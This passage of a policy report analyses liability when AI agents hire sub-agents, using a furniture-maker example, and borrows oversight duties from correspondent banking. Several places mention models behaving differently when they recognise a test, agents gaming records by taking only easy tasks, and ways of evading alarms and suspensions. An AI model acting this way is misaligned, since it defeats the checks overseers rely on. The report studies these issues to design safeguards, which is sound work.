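If the subagency rule applies, the firm does not have to prove whether B or C made the mistake, since B's company is responsible to it for both. This is the rule's main advantage when logs are missing. The firm would still have to show that the booking was a failure and not just a poor bargain, because its own instructions allowed A to spend up to $10,000. If B's company promised to find the cheapest suitable carrier, it broke that promise. If it promised only a carrier within the budget, the firm would have to show that B's company or C's company was careless.

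If B's company charged $50 for the job and its terms cap compensation at that price, the firm could win its case and receive only $50. The firm might sue C's company instead, because a subagent owes duties to the principal directly and the cap in B's terms would not necessarily protect C's company. But it would have to prove an agency relationship with a company it had never heard of, and the lawsuit could easily cost more than $3,400.

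The firm could also accuse B's company of negligent selection (failing to take reasonable care in choosing someone for a job) or negligent supervision (failing to monitor them reasonably). If C's public marketplace record showed three complaints about inflated prices, B's company should probably have checked it, and the firm could use it as evidence. If the record was clean, the firm would need B's log to find out what other information and offers B had and whether B checked C's work. Many American courts also refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses that a contract already covers.

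A claim against A's developer looks even weaker. The firm would have to show that A was defective or that the license promised more than A delivered, and the developer could reply that the firm set the budget and never told A to compare quotes.

### The customers' claims over the order file

The customers have a contract only with the furniture maker. They could argue that the firm was careless to give A the whole file without limiting its use, and to let A hire B without any check. Much of the evidence is in the firm's instructions and A's log, which a court can order the firm to produce.

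The firm is not automatically liable for what C's company did. An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, but C's company decides how to do its job, so it is unlikely to count as an employee. The customers would have to show that the firm itself was careless.

The firm cannot defend itself by claiming that A passed on the file autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars that defense for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

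Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which company loses the defense when several companies' systems interact. The statute's wording seems broad enough to cover all of them, but it does not divide the loss among them. C's company cannot blame C, but it can still blame B's company for attaching the file without a limit, and B's company can blame the furniture maker for the same omission. To choose between them, a court needs to see what passed at each hop.

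Under another California statute, *Ca. Civ. Code § 2351*, an agent that lawfully appoints a subagent is not responsible to third persons for what the subagent does. B's company could therefore be responsible to the furniture maker for C's conduct but not to the customers. The customers could still sue B's company for its own conduct, since B gave C the file.

Their claim against C's company is easier to prove at first, because the carriers still have the messages C sent. The outcome depends on whether C's company should have known not to use the file B supplied for the job.

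| Defendant | What the customers would argue | Evidence they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker | It released the file without a limit or any check on B | Its instructions and A's log |
| B's company | It gave C more data than the job required | The message from B to C |
| C's company | It sent the file to carriers that did not need it | The carriers' messages, and what B told C |

If the customers prove that several companies contributed to the harm, they could sue those companies together as joint tortfeasors, meaning parties whose wrongs combined to cause the same harm. Without records from B or C, the customers might still win against the furniture maker alone.

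The customers also have to prove a loss. A few unwanted calls cause little loss, and American courts often reject claims over leaked data when nobody has misused it. California's consumer privacy law lets people sue without proving a loss, but only over breaches that expose more sensitive details, such as Social Security numbers.

European customers would have a better case under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The GDPR also has its own version of the subagency rule. A company that handles personal data for a client needs the client's written permission, specific or general, before it brings in another company, and it remains fully liable to the client if that other company fails in its data protection duties. If B's company handled the order file on the furniture maker's behalf, it would have needed permission before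 B hired C, and the furniture maker could recover from B's company what C's failure had cost.

### When a sub-agent counts as a component

Under US law, a claimant can hold the seller of a defective product liable without proving that it was careless, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. Software has features of both products and services.

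When a defective part causes harm, the claimant may be able to sue the maker of the part or the company that assembled the product. Srinivasan argues that this approach assumes someone chose the parts in advance. A's developer did not choose C and may not have known it existed. A court would have to decide whether the developer "assembled" a product that A and B put together during a job.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* partly settles who is liable. It treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product and makes the developer liable without proof of fault. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A later update that substantially changes an older agent can bring that agent under the directive.

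The directive would not help anyone in the furniture maker's case. Only individuals can claim under it, so the firm could not. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of personal data. It excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, so neither the $3,400 nor the leaked telephone numbers would count.

Suppose someone in Hungary asks a new personal assistant agent to tidy a photo library. The assistant hires a storage agent from another company, which deletes 4,000 family pictures, and a specialist charges €600 to recover them. The storage agent's developer could be liable for its defective product. The assistant's developer would also be liable for the storage agent if it authorized the connection, for example by presenting the storage agent as part of its product.

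The result is less clear if the assistant found the storage agent on an open marketplace. Under the directive, a developer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The assistant's developer could argue that it did no more than this. The owner of the pictures could reply that the assistant was defective because it gave a stranger's software the power to delete files. Courts judging a product's safety must consider how other products used with it will foreseeably affect it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behavior.

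The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the owner only has to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm. If both developers are liable, the owner can collect the full €600 from either one, and neither can use its terms of service to avoid liability.

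A marketplace can also be liable if it leads an average consumer to believe that it supplies the agent and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked. Such a marketplace has a financial reason to know who is behind each listing.

National parliaments must write the directive into their own law, and many were late. The law firm Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished by the summer of 2026 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve others that had drafts. In Austria, public consultation on a draft ended only on November 12, and the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so a consumer in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing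 the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that national drafts differed on compensation for distress and disclosure of evidence, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

### The EU AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation. It divides duties between a provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. In the running example, A's developer is the provider of A, and the furniture maker is the deployer. B's company provides B and probably also deploys it.

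According to Srinivasan, these roles leave a gap when an agent calls on another company's tool during a task, because several providers and deployers are involved and none can see the whole chain. Most of the Act's detailed duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and freight booking would probably not qualify. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

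Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework written specifically for AI agents. It is guidance on good practice and gives an injured customer no new right to sue, but a court might use such guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Four ways to divide the loss

Srinivasan wants legislators to decide how several companies should share liability when their agents combined without a person's approval. She mentions joint liability, proportional shares and a presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent. Another option is to hold the deployer liable because it chose to use agents.

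Suppose the customers' losses come to $30,000. A court puts 10% of the fault on A's developer, 20% on the furniture maker, 30% on B's company and 40% on C's company, which is bankrupt. The table shows what each company would pay the customers:

| Rule | A's developer | Furniture maker | B's company | Customers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent's developer pays | $30,000 | $0 | $0 | $30,000 |
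| Deployer pays | $0 | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Proportional shares | $3,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 |
| Joint liability | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 |

The last row assumes that the three solvent companies later divide C's share in proportion to their own fault.

**The coordinating agent's developer.** Under a presumption of liability, A's developer would pay unless it could prove that someone else should. The customers would have to find only the company that decides how A chooses sub-agents and what A records. Good records would be that company's best defense, so it would have a reason to keep them. However, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* objects that holding only the coordinator liable gives sub-agents no reason to improve. Another objection is that A's developer did not give A the order file. B also coordinated C's work, so the law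 would have to specify whether the presumption also applies to B's company.

**The deployer**, here the furniture maker, could be held liable. The customers already know it, it profits from using agents, and it could have kept telephone numbers out of the file. Making it pay would encourage it to be careful with the next file. But it may be unable to see whom its agent hires, and one large claim could ruin a small firm. B's and C's companies would also have little reason to improve if their terms stopped the furniture maker from recovering its costs from them.

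**Proportional shares.** This rule comes closest to charging each company for its own mistakes. It also needs the most evidence, because a court must know what each company did before it can set percentages. A fixed formula based on delegated authority would need less evidence, but could reward a company for handing over more of the job. When a company cannot pay, the customers bear its share of the loss, which is $12,000 in the example.

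Under **joint liability**, the customers can collect their full damages from any liable company, and the companies settle their shares among themselves. The EU uses this rule for defective products. A careful company with money may have to pay for a careless one without any. Such companies might respond as correspondent banks did and refuse to deal with small or unfamiliar partners. The customers must also prove that a company is liable before they can collect from it.

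Chang sees less need for new rules, at least in hiring. Agency law can place liability on the company that makes the decision, and contracts can then shift the cost. Workday already negotiates such terms with more than 10,000 customers. Srinivasan regards missing records as the central problem, which partly supports the view that existing law would be enough if courts had the evidence. She wants a legal duty to log every handoff and to link every agent to its developer.

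If records showed that B had dropped a limit on customer data, a court could find B's company at fault under ordinary negligence law. But even with those records, the victim would recover little or nothing if compensation were capped at $50, the company were bankrupt, or the only harm were an unwanted call, which a California court would not compensate.

Companies can also bargain with each other over who bears a risk, but the sixty customers had no chance to bargain with B's or C's company. This is a good reason to prefer joint liability for harm to outsiders, and to leave losses between the companies, such as the $3,400, mainly to their contracts.

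None of these rules deals directly with the company that developed an agent's underlying model. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. If B's company runs B on a model that anyone can download, Chang would not treat the model's publisher as an agent, because B's company delegated nothing to it.

### The employee who clicked "approve"

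Inside a company, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish called this danger the "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. She developed the idea from accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention centered on the operators' errors, even though the equipment's design had made them more likely.

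Suppose a purchasing clerk at the furniture maker received forty requests one morning, including one to let B hire C for a $9,400 booking. The request did not mention the order file. The clerk approved it, and the firm later disciplined the clerk for the leak.

The law protects the clerk's savings better than the clerk's job. The customers would normally sue the firm, because it has more money and is liable for wrongs its employees commit at work. The clerk could be liable too. A federal appeals court went further in a 1993 employment discrimination case and refused to hold individual supervisors liable, partly because they have limited resources. Neither rule stops an employer from dismissing the employee.

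B's company might also use the clerk's approval to argue that a person made the decision. Chang rejects a similar argument about hiring software, reasoning that if recruiters can overrule its recommendations but almost never do, the vendor in effect makes the decision and should count as an agent. The same reasoning would apply to a clerk who saw only a name and a price.

A court would need evidence of how the clerk's review worked in practice. The firm could record what information each request contained, how long the clerk had to consider it and how often clerks refused. If clerks had approved 2,000 requests in a row, each within a few seconds, the record would support the clerk's account that nobody expected a real review.

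## Which banking duties would work for AI agents

In most of the cases from banking and AI, one party had the information that another needed:

| Case | Missing information | Who could have supplied it | Who bore the loss | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American International Bank (AIB) | That a fraudulent bank was using its US accounts | AIB, or company records in Antigua | Businesses that paid fees for loans | Congress banned accounts for shell banks and required questions about some nested banks |
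| HSBC | How weak HSBC Mexico's controls were | HSBC Mexico and head office | HSBC's shareholders | HSBC's US bank began checking affiliates |
| Danske Bank | Who owned its customers, and that its Estonian branch had no automated monitoring | Danske | Danske's shareholders | Danske closed the branch's non-resident business |
| Deutsche Bank | Little, since it had given Danske's branch its worst risk score | Nobody needed to | Deutsche Bank's shareholders | It stopped the branch's payments in 2015 |
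| BNP Paribas | The names of customers under sanctions | BNP Paribas | BNP Paribas's shareholders | Swift made names compulsory in cover payments, and US authorities restricted the bank's dollar clearing |
| Synapse | How much each customer owned | Synapse and its partner banks | The apps' customers | The FDIC proposed daily reconciliation |
| Hugging Face | Who was running the agents | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face replaced exposed credentials |
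| Dahabshiil and the Pacific banks | How risky each of them really was | Their own records, supervisors and former banks | Honest customers | The World Bank began offering temporary services in the Pacific |
| RentAHuman | Who was hiring, and why | The hirers and the site | At least one unpaid worker | Few later listings labelled the hirer as an agent |
| Amazon and Perplexity | That a visitor was an AI agent | Perplexity | Still in dispute | Amazon turned to contract law |

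Deutsche Bank is the exception. It knew enough to close the account but had no rule requiring it to decide. A duty to gather information therefore achieves little without a duty to act on it.

### How agents differ from banks

Correspondent banks are few and easy to find. FinCEN's 2025 *Supporting Statement*, which estimates the cost of some of its rules, counts 104 US institutions that hold accounts for foreign banks. Each foreign bank normally has a license and a supervisor. But a developer can create an AI agent in seconds and replace it just as quickly after a bad review. A register of agents does not solve this by itself. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites research that found many entries in one type of agent registry were placeholders for agents that did no work.

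Inspection may matter as much as the duties. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, compare American banks with money transmitters and similar businesses. Both have duties to prevent money laundering, but supervisors examine banks closely, while the tax authority does little to inspect the others. Banks spend more on compliance and seem to comply better. AI agents have no inspector, so a duty copied from banking could be even less effective for them than for money transmitters.

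Agents also change faster than banks. Gong notes that a model update can alter the risk an agent poses even if its spending permissions stay the same. A test of B could therefore be out of date the next day, whereas a US bank can rely on a foreign bank's certificate of ownership for three years.

Sharing a model can make agents' errors coincide, but it also means that a fault found in one agent is evidence that every other agent on that model may have it. By contrast, the weaknesses at Danske's Estonian branch revealed little about other banks.

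The biggest advantage of agents is that customers can test them before hiring. Suppose B completes 3,000 simulated freight jobs without leaking any data. If it leaked data on 1 job in 1,000, it would have about a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so its true leak rate in jobs like these is probably lower. At 5 cents a job, the tests would cost $150. By comparison, FinCEN estimates that a single foreign bank's certificate takes four hours of work, or $480, and a banker quoted by TXF put the average cost of maintaining a correspondent relationship at $75,000.

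However, Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that leading models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently during it. Simulated jobs are therefore most useful when B cannot tell them from real ones.

An agent can also log every message it sends. JPMorgan had to visit Estonia to learn that Danske's staff would advise clients on how to avoid its questions, but a complete log of the staff's messages would have contained that advice.

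### Assessing the next party's controls

A would assess B before hiring it, and B would assess C. Danske's false forms show why a questionnaire is not enough. A could instead give B an invented order file and track where it goes. A could also offer B several booking agents, including one known to be careless, and see which B hires. These tests resemble randomly sampling a respondent's customer files, but A would not need B's permission to see real customers' files.

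The $150 test costs more than a small job is worth, so it would make sense for an independent tester to test each version of B once and share the results. Split among 1,000 customers, the test would cost 15 cents each.

B's company could submit a careful version of B for the test and then run a cheaper model on real jobs. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could also build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A single inspection is easy to prepare for, as AIB's client bank showed. Unannounced test jobs, mixed in with ordinary work, would be harder to evade.

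This duty therefore depends on an auditor that B's company does not control and a register that links each result to a model version. Given the HSBC case, the same tests should also apply to agents from A's own corporate group.

### Disclosing further sub-agents

B would tell A before hiring C, and C would report any hires of its own through B. Sending the message takes almost no effort, but B's company risks losing business if the furniture maker then hires C directly.

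B could evade this duty by leaving an agent off its list, much as AIB gave false assurances about its clients, and A could not tell from the list that an agent was missing. The duty is easier to enforce for money than for data. If the payment service accepts instructions only from listed agents, an unlisted agent cannot spend the furniture maker's money, but B can still send the order file to anyone once it has a copy.

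A could avoid this by keeping the file and releasing it only to approved agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate rules on which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent that is good at its own job may be a poor judge of other agents. The agent might have to consult an outside verifier before passing on a permission, and the verifier could ask why C needs telephone numbers to get a quote.

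Disclosure also depends on being able to trace an agent to a company. Cloud providers could help, because they do business with whoever runs the software. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends that the US government require cloud providers to verify customers who use very large amounts of computing power. The proposed threshold is meant to catch developers of the most powerful models, so a freight agent would fall far below it.

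### Passing on the client and the limits

A, B and C would each pass on the client's identity, or a code for it, along with the limits on spending and data. This duty addresses the furniture maker's leak most directly, since C may have sent out the file only because nobody told it not to.

This duty would require agents to add a few lines of text, though it may reduce the client's privacy. A similar duty has been more contentious in banking. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to require identifying information on much smaller international payments than existing rules cover.

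As BNP Paribas's satellite banks showed, a misleading name can defeat a compulsory field, so the duty protects against carelessness better than against deceit.

Swift could reject incomplete messages because banks shared its network. Agents have no equivalent network, and Gong finds no common format for the evidence behind an agent's payment. Gong proposes an "evidence envelope" that would link the client's instruction and budget to the quote, the payment and proof of delivery. A marketplace could refuse jobs that lack this envelope, but B could still hire C elsewhere.

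### Answering questions about a particular action

A correspondent that asks about a payment usually gets an answer after the money has moved. Agents could answer in seconds, so before C sends the order file to a carrier, A could ask B why the carrier needs it, and B could ask C. If each question cost a cent, asking about all 15 actions in the furniture maker's case would cost 15 cents, plus record-keeping.

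An agent may give a false answer without intending to, as Ash did, so a useful answer would include the original record, such as C's message to the carrier.

B's company could also refuse to answer. Regulators can fine banks heavily for this. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator announced a $50 million penalty against Swedbank, a Swedish bank, for withholding information about its dealings with the law firm at the center of the Panama Papers leak. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the penalty was for the bank's lack of candor, not for money laundering. A regulator with this power can fine a company for withholding information even when it cannot prove the underlying offense.

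Without a regulator, the furniture maker could hold B's $50 fee in escrow until B answered, but losing $50 would not persuade a company to hand over records that could support a $30,000 claim against it. Outsiders such as Hugging Face, which at first did not know whom to ask, have even less power to get answers.

### Suspending work when checks fail

US banks must obtain ownership records from a foreign bank within 30 days of opening its account and renew them at least every three years. If a US bank has reason to doubt the records, the foreign bank has 90 days to confirm or correct them. If a deadline passes without the required information, the US bank must close all the foreign bank's accounts and cannot reopen them until it has that information, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*.

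For agents, the deadline could be seconds. Tomašev and colleagues describe automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel credentials along the whole chain if an agent's reputation suddenly drops or it behaves suspiciously. A would suspend B, and the payment service would stop accepting credentials that depended on B's.

The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose 1,000 jobs in a million go badly wrong, and an alarm catches 95% of these but also stops 1% of the good jobs. It would stop 950 bad jobs and 9,990 good ones, so about nine in ten suspensions would be mistakes. Gong recommends matching the response to the risk: routine small payments continue, a person reviews any unfamiliar supplier, and only a severe anomaly leads to the agent's suspension. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest naming a backup agent in advance, because many sudden replacements could overwhelm the market.

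B could evade an alarm by splitting a large payment into small ones. Bank customers did the same to stay below the cash-reporting threshold, until Congress banned it. B's company could also relaunch B under a new name, so a suspension needs to apply to the company. Honest companies would then need somebody to hear their appeals quickly.

### Penalties that encourage checks

With different penalties, the small carrier might check agents instead of blocking them all. It earns $400 a year from their bookings and faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $5 million claim. Suppose it can now spend $60 a year on checks that reduce this chance by a quarter.

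A safe harbor protects a firm from liability if it has taken specified steps, here the $60 of checks. A cap would limit the claim to $1 million. Compulsory insurance would cover the whole claim, for a premium 10% above the average cost of claims. The carrier's expected yearly result under each rule would be:

| Rule | Accept agents without checks | Accept agents with checks | Best choice for the carrier | Average loss left with victims |
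|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | −$100 | −$35 | Block agents | $0 |
| Safe harbor | −$100 | $340 | Accept and check | $375 |
| Liability cap | $300 | $265 | Accept without checks | $400 |
| Compulsory insurance | −$150 | −$72.50 | Block agents | $0 |

With the cap, the carrier keeps doing business with agents, but checking wastes money because $60 of checks saves only $25. Insurance makes checking worthwhile because the checks lower the premium by $137.50, but the bookings still lose money.

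The safe harbor is the only one of these rules that leads the carrier to both accept agents and check them, but it leaves victims to bear the loss. Lawmakers could address this by requiring B's and C's companies to carry insurance. Even then, the checks and claims would cost $35 a year more than the carrier earns, before the insurer's overhead. The arrangement would be worthwhile only if the carrier's customers gained more than that from booking through agents.

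Banks already have a safe harbor for some duties. A US bank that obtains a foreign bank's certificate every three years is treated as meeting the rules on shell banks and ownership records, unless it has reason to doubt the certificate. FinCEN estimates the total cost at about $8.8 million a year. A bank that closes an account because the foreign bank did not provide the certificate or confirm doubtful information is also immune from lawsuits over the closure. That immunity would have eased Bank of America's fear of being sued, but it also makes closing accounts easier. A similar rule for agents could require the company to give B a reason and a chance to correct the problem before ending the relationship.

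US regulators proposed broader protection in 2026. Under FinCEN's April proposal, a bank with a properly established program would face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic failure" to maintain it, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain’t Exactly Clear* calls this phrase and others imprecise. A vague safe harbor may not reassure banks already unsure how far their checks must go.

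A safe harbor can also reward companies for paperwork. US institutions filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from 280,000 in 2002, and Judge and Kashyap could not tell how much of the increase was defensive. Agents could produce millions of worthless compliance checks for almost nothing. Protection should therefore depend on tests that a bad agent would probably fail, not on how many checks a company has on file.

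In April 2026 researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and other organizations proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow and collateral with optional insurance for losses that agents cause. Lichtenberg reports in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026) that the researchers expect pricing the risk to be the main obstacle to this insurance. Pricing is harder when customers' agents share a model, because one fault can cause many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 customers like the carrier would expect one $5 million claim in an average year. If a faulty model update caused claims from 1% of them at once, the insurer would owe $500 million.

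### Whether anti-money-laundering rules stop much crime

If the banking rules do not work, there is little reason to copy them. *Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020) estimates that they affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) says authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year in criminal funds, while compliance costs more than $300 billion. Pol admits that the data are poor. Judge and Kashyap cite UN and Europol estimates of 0.2% to 1.1%, which are higher but still very low.

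However, the share of criminal money seized captures only part of the rules' benefit. If the rules deterred most laundering, authorities would have little left to seize. Investigators also use banks' reports for purposes other than recovering money. In a survey of more than 5,000 staff at six US law enforcement agencies, 72% of respondents had used them in existing investigations. The tax authority's investigators found a related bank report on the main suspect in over 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution, though this does not show how many of those cases would have failed without the reports.

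*No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) provides stronger evidence by comparing countries undergoing a FATF review with similar countries that were not. FATF sets the schedule well in advance, and countries make most of their improvements around a review. In the four years after a review, detected money laundering cases rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change. Trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%.

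Fracassi and colleagues warn that finding no measurable effect on crime does not prove the rules failed. Better detection can raise recorded crime while deterrence lowers it, and four years may be too short to show an effect. The detection explanation is weaker for drug prices and overdoses, which also did not change measurably but do not depend on how many criminals the police catch. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the rules uncover more laundering, but not yet that they reduce the crimes behind it.

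Stricter rules may also move crime elsewhere. A study by Colella, Maskus and Peri, described in Università della Svizzera italiana's *Money laundering* (2025), found that reforms in Caribbean tax havens led to more laundering in the United States, through front companies and real estate. Careless or dishonest agents could likewise move to marketplaces that impose no such duties.

Still, it should be easier to find out whether such duties work for agents than for banks. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, and the UN's estimate runs from $800 billion to $2 trillion a year, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). But researchers can give two groups of agents the same invented order file, impose a duty on only one group and count the leaks in each. This experiment would cost little and could show that a duty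 is useless before any law requires it.
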